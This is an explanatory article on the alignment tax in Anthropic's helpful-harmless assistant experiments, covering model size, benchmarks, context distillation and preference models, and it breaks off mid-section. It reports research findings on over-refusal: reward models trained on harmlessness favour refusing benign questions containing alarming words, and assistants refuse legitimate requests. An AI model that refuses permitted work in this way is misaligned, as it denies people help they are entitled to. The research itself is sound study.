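# The Alignment Tax and Model Size in the Helpful-Harmless Assistant Experiments of 2021 and 2022

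## What an alignment tax is and which models were compared

In 2021 and 2022 the AI company Anthropic turned language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, into helpful and harmless assistants, and used standard tests to compare each assistant with its original model. The small models lost accuracy, while the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, mostly kept theirs or gained some.

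A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model trained only to predict tokens is a base model. It continues documents, and its training doesn't reward helpfulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example chosen to illustrate this. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments.

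Turning such a model into an assistant requires either putting a text in front of every question or training the model further. Alignment means fitting an AI system to what people want from it, and the alignment tax is the capability the system loses in the process.

### The measure

For a model with N parameters, the quantity of interest is a difference between two accuracies, where accuracy is the percentage of test items that a model gets right:

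Δ(N) = accuracy of the assistant version at size N − accuracy of the base model at size N

A negative Δ is an alignment tax, and a positive Δ is an alignment bonus. The crossover size is the model size at which Δ changes sign. Both terms in Δ must come from models of the same size, so a 52-billion-parameter assistant beating a 13-billion-parameter base model is not evidence for or against a tax.

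In a made-up example, a small base model scores 40% on a test and its assistant version scores 34%, while a large base model scores 60% and its assistant version scores 63%. Δ is then −6 percentage points for the small model and +3 for the large one. In relative terms, the small model loses 15% of its score (6 out of 40) and the large one gains 5% (3 out of 60). A six-point drop for the large model would be a relative loss of only 10%.

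Guessing complicates this further. Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, so the small model in the example scored only 15 points above chance, and it lost 6 of them, or 40%. A model at 27% could lose only about two points before reaching chance. A very small model can therefore show a small tax because it has little accuracy above chance to lose. Anthropic's graphs show plain accuracy, so taxes read off them are absolute, in percentage points.

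### Where the term comes from

The earliest quotation under Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano at EA Global in San Francisco in 2019. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent. He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier made a related argument about time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned advanced AI takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing and cannot do everything the fastest way. His working estimate was that it would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that takes every shortcut.

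Both men had far more capable future systems in mind. Researchers in 2021 and 2022 measured a narrower cost. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the frog example, later described three kinds of tax in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money, computing and staff time that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Anthropic's benchmark comparisons measure only the performance tax.

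The development tax was modest at the time. Ouyang and colleagues put the computing needed to train the largest version of their assistant, InstructGPT, at 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Leike's rough guess for the whole effort, including people, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. He added that most of this cost does not depend on model size, so its share of the budget would shrink as models grow.

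InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3 on several public tests of question answering and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of performance a tax. They argue that a tax gives people a reason to use models that are less aligned but more capable, and that a technique with a high tax may never be adopted. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He concedes that the products differed in other ways too, so the case is only suggestive.

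He also notes that benchmarks can miss changes in how useful a model is. Base models are awkward to use, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred the assistant version to a base model of similar size, but standard tests don't measure that improvement. A set of science questions also doesn't measure the loss when an assistant refuses legitimate requests.

Model size matters to the adoption argument because a tax that grew with size would give the builders of the strongest systems the most reason to skip alignment. A tax that shrank with size would weaken that incentive for those systems, where the stakes are higher. Testing a single model cannot show whether the tax grows or shrinks, and results from a small model alone can be misleading.

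### The two Anthropic papers

In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues tested about the mildest intervention possible, placing a long text before the question, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found little alignment tax in large models but warned that heavier interventions might still impose one. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues tested a heavier intervention in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which gives the clearest result on how the tax varies with model size. They note that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

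Askell and colleagues (2021) count an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). A helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks, and steers people away from ill-informed requests, such as building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that it is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not claim abilities it lacks. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to help build a bomb. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that all three criteria are somewhat subjective, and that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful.

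Bai and colleagues narrowed the goal to helpfulness and harmlessness. They thought methods other than human feedback might work better for honesty, though they told the paid workers who judged the models' responses that lying isn't helpful. Otherwise they mostly let the workers decide what "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" meant.

### Seven sizes and four versions

The seven models have 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each is three to five times the size of the one before, and the largest is four thousand times the size of the smallest. If the crossover falls in the nearly fivefold gap between 2.7 billion and 13 billion, these models can't be used to locate it more precisely.

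All seven models are decoder-only transformers with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a context window of 8,192 tokens. Askell and colleagues trained each on 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages and books, with about 10% Python code, so the small models had much more training text per parameter than the large ones.

These parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The omission matters most for the small models. The length of each list, the model's width, is always 128 times the number of layers, and a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters outside the table. The 13M model therefore has 4 layers and a width of 512, and its table would add some 34 million parameters, well over twice the rest of the model. The 52B model works out at 64 layers, and its table would add about 1%. The same formula gives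 12.6 billion parameters for a 40-layer model, which is probably why the papers call the same model 13B in some places and 12B in others.

At each size there are up to four versions to compare:

- the base model;
- the prompted model, which is the base model with the HHH prompt in front of every input, a 4,600-word text of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant;
- the context-distilled model, which further training has taught to behave as if the prompt were there, so that the prompt itself can go;
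- the RLHF model, which has gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards responses of the kind people prefer.

The 2021 paper compares the base, prompted and context-distilled versions of the models, and the main benchmark graph in the 2022 paper compares RLHF models with base models. RLHF training started from the context-distilled models, so a gap between an RLHF model and its base model includes the effects of both context distillation and RLHF. For the programming tests, Anthropic first trained the models further on Python code, and used these code-trained models as the baseline without assistant training.

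Besides the four versions, the papers describe preference models, which score responses instead of writing them. A preference model takes a conversation that ends in a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that response. RLHF uses this number as the reward. Anthropic trained the preference models on pairs of responses from which a human had chosen one. A preference model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the human's choice the higher score, so it doesn't measure the alignment tax. Preference models come in the same seven sizes, so "the 52B model" in a graph can be either an assistant or a preference model.

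### The benchmarks

The tests below show whether an assistant keeps the base model's abilities after alignment training. None of them was written to check whether an assistant is helpful or harmless.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tax measured by |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among four answers to exam questions from many academic subjects, abstract algebra among them | Bai and colleagues |
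| Lambada | Supply the last word of a passage, which takes an understanding of the wider context | Both |
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation of a short scene: a man sitting on a roof starts pulling up roofing, and does not wrap a pair of skis | Bai and colleagues |
| OpenBookQA | Choose among four answers to elementary science questions, such as what kind of animal an angler fish is | Bai and colleagues |
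| ARC | Choose among answers to school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | Bai and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question with no options given; several wordings count as correct | Bai and colleagues |
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function from a description; automatic tests decide whether it works | Both |
| QuixBugs | Write a short Python function; the original task was to repair a faulty one | Askell and colleagues |

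The best-known graph in the 2022 paper plots the mean accuracy on seven tests rather than each result separately. The tests are MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, the two ARC sets and TriviaQA. Three of the seven cover school science, so that subject weighs heavily in the mean. The mean also obscures the result on TriviaQA, the only one of the seven on which the 13B and 52B RLHF models failed to beat their base models.

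Researchers can put the same question to a model in two ways. A zero-shot input contains no solved examples, while a few-shot input begins with several solved items of the same kind. For example, one TriviaQA question asks which musical featured the song "The Street Where You Live", and a few-shot input would put a handful of other trivia questions and their answers before it. The model's parameters are the same in both cases. The examples only show that an answer should come next and what form it should take. This can help a base model a good deal, since without examples it may treat the question as a line in a document and continue the document. An assistant's training or prompt already makes an answer the likely continuation.

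The distinction between zero-shot and few-shot tests is a little less clear for the prompted models, because 4,600 words of sample conversation come before the question even in a zero-shot test. Those conversations are not solved items from the benchmark, though, and Askell and colleagues class the results as zero-shot. In Bai and colleagues' zero-shot tests, the two largest RLHF models did better than base models of the same size. When the input included solved examples, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

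## Prompting and context distillation

The easiest way to make a base model act as an assistant is to change its input without changing its parameters. If the input begins with a long series of conversations in which an assistant answers well, the most likely continuation after a new question is another answer in the same style. Askell and colleagues wrote the HHH prompt for this purpose.

### What the prompt contains

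The GitHub user jareddk published the full prompt in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It begins with a short description of an assistant that is helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", followed by 14 conversations. People ask whether to salt the water for spaghetti, what a famous physics abstract means, whether a friendly message after a job interview is good news, and how to deal with a friend's unruly child. The assistant often admits doubt. When someone asks about Bangladesh's June 1996 general election, it first recommends Google or Wikipedia, and answers from memory only when the person has no internet access.

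Each turn begins with a label for the speaker, so the model also learns the format from the prompt. The model ends its response by producing the label that opens the human's next turn. Two of the conversations contain Python code, but the code in one would not run because a loop begins with a capital "For" and text is in curly quotation marks.

Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote the prompt ad hoc before their team had built any tests, and nobody tuned it to improve scores. None of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. In the closest case, a person asks whether women should stay home and be housewives. The assistant declines to give a "right answer" on a disputed moral question, and when pressed it explains the United Nations' position on women's rights.

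Askell and colleagues found that prompted models often avoided harmful behavior. They wrote about 200 test items, each a query with a better and a worse response, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behavior. They scored each response by log[P(a|q)/P(a)], which measures how much more probable response *a* becomes given query *q*. Raw probabilities would have penalized long responses regardless of quality. The prompt raised accuracy on these items, including the harmlessness items, and raised it more in larger models. They call this encouraging but unsurprising, since larger models are known to learn more from their context. However, there were few items, and people who worked on the prompt also helped write them.

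The prompt also made the models' text less toxic, according to an automatic detector. For openings that were already toxic, the reduction grew with model size. Prompted models tended to write the human's reply as well, typically a cheerful thank-you, and those replies lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues therefore blocked the models from writing the human's part.

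Later researchers tried much shorter prompts on stronger base models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), a method called URIAL used one, three or eight sample exchanges, and the longest version was 2,026 tokens. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for its officially finetuned version. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that on the first turn of a conversation, base models with URIAL were competitive with their finetuned versions but behind them in all but two cases, and that on the second turn they were significantly worse. The suspected cause is that URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, whereas most of the conversations in the HHH prompt are longer.

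### Why training on the prompt is different

The HHH prompt took up roughly four fifths of the 8,192-token context window, leaving only about 1,500 tokens for other text. The model also had to process the prompt for every question unless the software could store and reuse that work.

Finetuning the model on the prompt itself has two drawbacks. The prompt is only 4,600 words long, so the model can easily overfit to it. Finetuning also has a different effect from prompting. Let C be the context (here, the prompt) and X the text that comes after it. Prompting gives the model's distribution P(X|C) over the text that follows C, while finetuning on C shifts the model's general distribution P(X) toward text that resembles C.

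Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and finetuning with a counting example. If the input is the list 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63, a language model assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next number. Laplace's rule says that after n sunrises in a row, the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is about 1/n, which suggests the model should leave about a 1.6% chance that the next number isn't 64. If the model is instead finetuned on the list and then given an empty input, it does not assign a high probability to 64. With enough finetuning it becomes very confident about continuing a counting sequence that has already started, but it never learns that the first numbers should be 64 and 65.

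For the HHH prompt, the equivalent failure would be a model that has learned to write conversations about spaghetti and Thomas Jefferson. The aim was a model that responds to a new user as if the prompt's conversations were in its context.

### Context distillation step by step

Context distillation trains on P(X|C) directly. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

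Here p₀ is the original model, which is given the prompt C before the text X, and p_θ is the model being trained, with parameters θ, which is given only X. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. C is fixed, but X comes from a large body of ordinary text, so the training set can be large even though the prompt is short.

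In practice the procedure had three stages:

1. Anthropic put the HHH prompt and the label for a new human turn in front of many samples of text. Half of the samples were generic pretraining text. The other half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the question in the human's turn and the answer in the assistant's.
2. The 52B base model read each sample with the prompt in front. For every token after the prompt, Anthropic stored the 50 most probable next tokens and the logarithms of their probabilities.
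3. A model then read the same samples without the prompt, and training adjusted its parameters to bring its predictions closer to the stored ones. The 52B model supplied the targets for every size, so the small models were copying a much stronger one.

Storing 50 values saves a great deal of space, because the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens. All the others share a single 51st category that holds their total probability. If pᵢ is the stored probability of token i and qᵢ is the probability from the model in training, the loss at one position is

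Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + p_rest ln(p_rest/q_rest)

with the sum running over the 50 stored tokens. In a made-up case with only two stored tokens, suppose the prompted model gives 70% to "Sure", 20% to "Yes" and 10% to everything else, while the model in training gives 40%, 20% and 40%. The loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.25. Training reduces it mainly by moving probability from the remainder to "Sure". How the model spreads the remainder among the other tokens makes no difference to the loss.

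Bai and colleagues followed the same recipe in 2022, training on 350 million tokens in batches of 32 sequences. The learning rate started at 5% of the pretraining rate and fell steadily to zero. The 350 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the 400 billion used in pretraining, so this too was a light intervention.

Context distillation worked about as well as the full prompt on many of Anthropic's tests. On the roughly 200 alignment items, it also did better than finetuning on the prompt, but this advantage shrank considerably when Askell and colleagues put two short sample conversations in front of the finetuned and distilled models. Finetuning on the prompt may fall short in large part because it doesn't teach the model that a conversation has started, which a short prompt can signal.

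Context distillation is still in use, with one change relevant to the alignment tax. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that because the older form trains on fixed text, the model never learns to correct mistakes in its own writing. They also argue that its loss pushes a weak model to cover all of the prompted model's possible outputs, including ones the weak model cannot handle. Their version has the model write its own responses without the context, then scores each token against the predictions of a model that has the context. It also reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which favors concentrating on the most likely tokens.

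They tested both forms by distilling a system prompt for medical questions into models that were already assistants. Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without the prompt, 66.4% with it, 71.0% after the older form of distillation and 76.3% after theirs. Distillation can do better than the prompt it replaces, at least when the training data come from the same kind of task as the test.

They also tested an unrelated skill, following explicit instructions, after distilling a context of lessons from earlier attempts at math problems or puzzle games. The older form lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, and the newer one by 0.4 to 0.6. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the largest drop, but each model learned a different task, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

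### The programming tests

When Askell and colleagues tested a prompted model, they also put each benchmark item into a conversation. For HumanEval and QuixBugs, the human asks for help with a Python function, pastes in its signature and description, and explains that the body still needs to be written. The assistant's turn begins with "Sure thing, here you go!" and "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct", then repeats the signature and description, and the model has to write the body.

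The models had been further trained on 100 billion tokens of Python, about 45 billion of them unique, so training covered the code a little more than twice. All samples used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

Small models wrote significantly fewer working functions with the prompt than without it, while the 13B and 52B models wrote noticeably more. The crossover size on both benchmarks therefore lies between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. The two results are not independent, because QuixBugs in this form is almost the same kind of test as HumanEval. Askell and colleagues say they did not optimize the sampling settings, which were not the best for solving a problem in a single attempt. If the prompt makes a model's predictions more or less concentrated,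 a fixed temperature could favor either the prompted or the unprompted model.

It's also hard to tell which part of the input helped or hurt the models. The prompted models received 4,600 words of conversation, a request in plain English, a second copy of the function's description and an assurance that the code was correct. The assurance could well help a large model by itself, since in ordinary text, code that someone says they have tested is probably better than average. The gain was not trivial, since prompting a code model later did slightly better than RLHF in Anthropic's comparison.

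### Lambada and its formats

On Lambada, which tests last-word prediction, the human asks "Can you tell me a story?" and the assistant answers "Sure, here's a draft:", followed by the passage. Both the prompt and context distillation caused a small tax that did not vary significantly with model size. Unlike on code, the largest models got no bonus. The tax would still shrink in relative terms as models grow, but this pattern is much weaker than the one on code.

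The size of this tax is also uncertain because Lambada exists in several formats, and Askell and colleagues found that the choice of format changed accuracy far more than the prompt did. The official version is all in lower case, with a space before each full stop and words such as "didn't" split in two. A version from OpenAI has normal capitals and punctuation. A third format turns the passage into a fill-in-the-blank question and works very well when solved examples come first. They suggest that this sensitivity might itself count as an alignment failure, since the task is the same in each format. They also found that the HHH prompt did not narrow the gap between formats.

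*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored 76.2% on Lambada with no examples. In the fill-in-the-blank format, it scored 72.5% with one example, worse than with none, and 86.4% with several.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) offers a clearer comparison. It tested T0, a model trained on many tasks written as prompts. With the question in fill-in-the-blank form, T0 scored 27.8% on the official Lambada text and 40.5% on the cleaner version used for GPT-3. The team left Lambada out of its main evaluation, partly because of such discrepancies and partly because OpenAI had estimated that 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data.

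Anthropic's prompted and unprompted versions also differed in format, since only the prompted one had the story request and the "draft" line. The test is sensitive enough that those two lines could cause a small drop as easily as the 4,600 words before them.

### What human raters preferred

Anthropic also asked paid workers to compare models by talking to two at once. At every step, the workers saw one response from each model and picked the more helpful and honest one. The interface placed the responses at random and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that workers could not identify the larger model by its speed. This produced about 6,000 comparisons.

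All the models in the comparison had a prompt or had gone through context distillation. A base model on its own would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation, so these results give no direct measure of a tax. Among models with the full prompt, the row model won the following share of its comparisons with the column model:

| | 810M | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197M | 34% | 30% | 13% | 16% |
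| 810M | | 40% | 26% | 25% |
| 2.7B | | | 34% | 34% |
| 13B | | | | 45% |

Askell and colleagues converted these rates to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197M to 13B, then hardly changed. The table also shows this plateau. The 2.7B model won 34% of the time against both the 13B and 52B models, and the 197M model did slightly better against the 52B model than against the 13B model.

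Askell and colleagues do not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blame the raters, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the comparison with experts. The tasks may also be part of the cause. The instructions suggested tasks like teaching a third-grader about fractions or giving a recipe for a cherry tart, and a 13B model may do those about as well as a 52B model.

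The distilled 13B and 52B models each won 46% of comparisons against the full prompt, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation loses a little quality. A prompt with a single sample conversation won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt at 13B and 47% at 52B, so the full prompt's thirteen additional conversations produced only a modest gain with these raters.

### Does the prompt confuse small models?

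Askell and colleagues explain the loss on code by saying that the prompt confuses small models. They write "presumably" in the introduction but present the explanation as fact in the caption under the coding graphs. They did not run an experiment that isolates confusion. Such an experiment would keep the question's wording fixed and change only the text before it, for instance by replacing the HHH prompt with irrelevant text of the same length or with one short conversation. They had a one-conversation prompt but used it only in the human comparisons at 13B and 52B.

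The Lambada result counts against the general explanation that 4,600 words of unrelated conversation overwhelmed small models. If that were so, the tax on Lambada should also have been larger for them, and it wasn't.

Alternatively, the extra Python training may have done the damage. A hundred billion tokens of code may have weakened the small models' grasp of ordinary English, making conversational requests harder for them to follow. Askell and colleagues come close to this idea when they take the good results at 13B and 52B as a sign that those models can still process the English in the prompt. They also suggest a link between low alignment taxes in large models and an earlier finding that large models forget less during further training. A prompt changes no parameters, so it cannot cause forgetting, but the Python training could have. Testing the small models on Lambada before and after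 that training, with and without the prompt, would help separate the two explanations.

Later work on distraction gives the original explanation some support. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) measured how much irrelevant passages mislead a model that is answering questions, and in every family tested the 3B version was easier to distract than the larger ones. Falcon-3-3B looked especially distractible partly because it ignored the instruction to abstain when it had no answer. The "confusion" in the 2021 results could also include failures to follow instructions.

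*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) provides an even closer parallel. It tested models on problems accompanied by an irrelevant chat history, and every model tested got worse. Average performance fell by 20.4% for the 4B Qwen3 model and 16.1% for the 30B one, but Google's far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.6%, so greater capability gave little protection. The HHH prompt is a more favorable case than a random chat, since its conversations at least show the behavior the test requires.

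Model size may also change how context influences a model. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much a statement in the prompt raises the probability of various responses. Small models were more likely to repeat the words of the context. In larger models, the context did more to raise the probability of responses that did not appear in it, which the paper counts as greater distraction. For a response that matched the question, the effect in Qwen3 grew from 0.06 at 0.6B to 0.27 at 32B.

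That would fit the coding results fairly well. A small model that carries over words and phrases from 14 conversations will write worse functions, while a large model may pick up the general idea of a competent assistant. This is only an analogy, though, because the measure uses the probabilities of short responses, not the correctness of code.

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. A prompted model may only imitate a blend of what it has read, so it may sound honest while misrepresenting itself, for example by implying that it can book a flight. They also warned that more intensive methods might still carry an alignment tax, and this warning applies to RLHF, which depends on a preference model.

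## Preference models and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

RLHF depends on preference models, which later papers often call reward models. These models learned from the choices of paid workers. For helpfulness, the workers asked an assistant for help with any text-based task and picked the better of two responses at each turn, as in the earlier comparisons of prompted models.

The harmlessness data came from separate conversations in which workers tried to provoke bad behavior, such as helping plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic treated the other response as better. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, nearly all between responses from 52B models. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

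### From choices to scores

A preference model starts as an ordinary language model. Anthropic added an output that produces a single number, r, at a special marker after the end of the response. Askell and colleagues found that the marker improved accuracy, probably because one or two extra words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and without the marker the model has to predict whether the response is over. The model takes in the whole conversation but scores only the last response.

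The scores of two responses, A and B, give the probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A two-point lead gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding five to every score doesn't change any prediction. For the same reason, scores from different preference models can't be compared directly.

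For each pair, training reduces the loss ln(1 + exp(r_worse − r_better)), where "better" means the response the person preferred. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the better response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one, and it is largest when the model scores the worse response far above the better one.

Even a very good preference model will fall well short of 100% accuracy, because people disagree. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their workers more closely to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Those workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Accuracy in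 the low seventies may therefore be close to the limit for such data.

### Three stages of training

Every preference model went through the same language pretraining as the base models, then preference pretraining on public data, and finally finetuning on the workers' choices. The learning rate was 10% of the original rate in the second stage and 1% in the third.

The second stage exists because human comparisons are expensive, while the internet already holds millions of rough judgments of quality. Askell and colleagues collected them from three sites:

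| Source | The better text in each pair | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | The answer with more upvotes, with a bonus if the person who asked had accepted it | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | The comment with more upvotes, out of two that follow the same discussion | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The version of a section after an editor had undone suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

They converted each of these ranked pairs into two new pairs instead of training directly on the rankings. In one, the model had to score the better text higher when it was labeled "good" than when it was labeled "bad". In the other, it had to score the worse text higher when it was labeled "bad" than when it was labeled "good". After finetuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models pretrained on the rankings themselves. After 5,000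 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) proposes that a model pretrained on rankings learns a detailed order that it must later unlearn, because upvotes on Reddit don't rank texts as the final task does. The paper tests this on an artificial language of 676 symbols with an arbitrary ranking. Models that had first learned a heavily scrambled ranking needed more data to learn the right one than models that had only learned which symbols belonged in the top half.

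With 500 finetuning pairs, preference pretraining also clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain for large models was smaller. Preference pretraining may therefore explain some of the advantage of large preference models, though probably not much of it once they have been trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

Askell and colleagues also compared preference modeling with imitation learning, which trains a model only to reproduce the good examples. Preference modeling did much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but about the same when there were only two possible outcomes, such as code passing or failing its tests.

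### How accuracy grew with size and data

On the helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly fitted the accuracy of their preference models:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but it is probably e, as elsewhere in the paper. With that base, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point and doubling the parameters adds 0.5.

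Results from OpenAI are in the same range. Stiennon and colleagues measured gains of about 1.1 points per doubling of data and 1.8 per doubling of model size. In *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, the gains were 1.8 and 0.4. A base-10 logarithm would give 0.5 points for data and 0.2 for model size, less than the corresponding gains in either study. A base-2 logarithm would give 1.5 and 0.7, which these results cannot rule out.

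With 80,000 comparisons, the data term is zero. For the 13M model, ln(1.3 × 10⁷ / 10¹¹) is −8.95, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.72 − 0.063, or 65.7%. For the 52B model, the logarithm is −0.65 and the accuracy is 71.5%. Making the model four thousand times larger adds less than six points. If the logarithm were base 10, the 13M model's accuracy would be 69.3%, and the 52B model's would hardly change.

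Doubling the data raises preference model accuracy as much as making the model 4.4 times larger, whatever the base of the logarithms. A factor of 4.4 is about the gap between neighboring model sizes in Anthropic's series.

The formula describes a single dataset, and Bai and colleagues warn that other data behaved differently. When they trained on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. The trend was also less regular for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

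Good responses are also harder for preference models to tell apart than mediocre ones. Anthropic's final preference model was 74% accurate on comparisons between responses from the earliest assistants, 70% accurate when an earlier preference model had selected the responses, and 67% accurate when the responses came from RLHF models.

Later studies differ on how reliably more data helps. *WorldPM*, which used up to 15 million comparisons and models of up to 72 billion parameters, found that performance improved as a power law of both model size and dataset size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons and found that larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. On RewardBench, a separate test of preference models, more data sometimes lowered the score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a preference model trained on almost all popular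 public datasets combined did worse than one trained on a curated selection.

### Mixing helpful and harmless data

Bai and colleagues trained preference models on eleven mixtures, from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions varied.

Preference models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so these models must have learned a preference that was backward for the other test. That is plausible given how Anthropic collected the data, since the preferred response in a helpfulness comparison is usually the one that does more of what the person asked, and in a harmlessness comparison it is often the one that does less.

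Bai and colleagues show these results only as curves, but Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give numbers for smaller models trained on Anthropic's published data. One test pairs a refusal of a dangerous request with a response that complies. Preference models trained only on helpfulness scored the refusal higher in 0.2% of cases, and those trained only on harmlessness did so in 95.8%. Another test uses harmless questions that contain alarming words, where the right choice is to answer. The helpfulness-only models chose correctly in 91.4% of cases and the harmlessness-only models in 5.8%. Models trained on both kinds of data were right in 41.6% of cases on the first test and 63.9% on the second.

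In Anthropic's experiment, preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did much better than those trained on either alone. Large models were less sensitive to the proportions, and their average accuracy on the two tests stayed nearly flat across most mixtures, falling steeply only near the all-helpful and all-harmless ends. Small models' accuracy peaked more clearly in the middle and fell sooner on either side.

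A second experiment kept all the data and changed the weight of the harmlessness loss:

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model (13M) but by only 1.5 points in the 52B model. Setting λ to 2 or 3 gave a higher average accuracy on the two tests than setting it to 1, probably because the dataset had more than twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness comparisons, and the extra weight on harmlessness roughly restored the balance.

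Tanwar and Atanasova trained three sizes from each of two model families without preference pretraining, and their results provide a partial check on the size trend. The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on, so the mixed models were tested on both kinds.

| | Helpful data only | Harmless data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
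| SmolLM2, 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model trailed the average of the other two by about six points at the smallest size, four at the middle size and one at the largest. In GPT-2, by contrast, the gap was widest at the largest size, but results for the mixed model at that size varied much more between training runs than any others in the table. The SmolLM2 trend agrees with Anthropic's, but at far smaller sizes, so it doesn't show that a given parameter count removes the conflict.

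### Why the conflict shrinks

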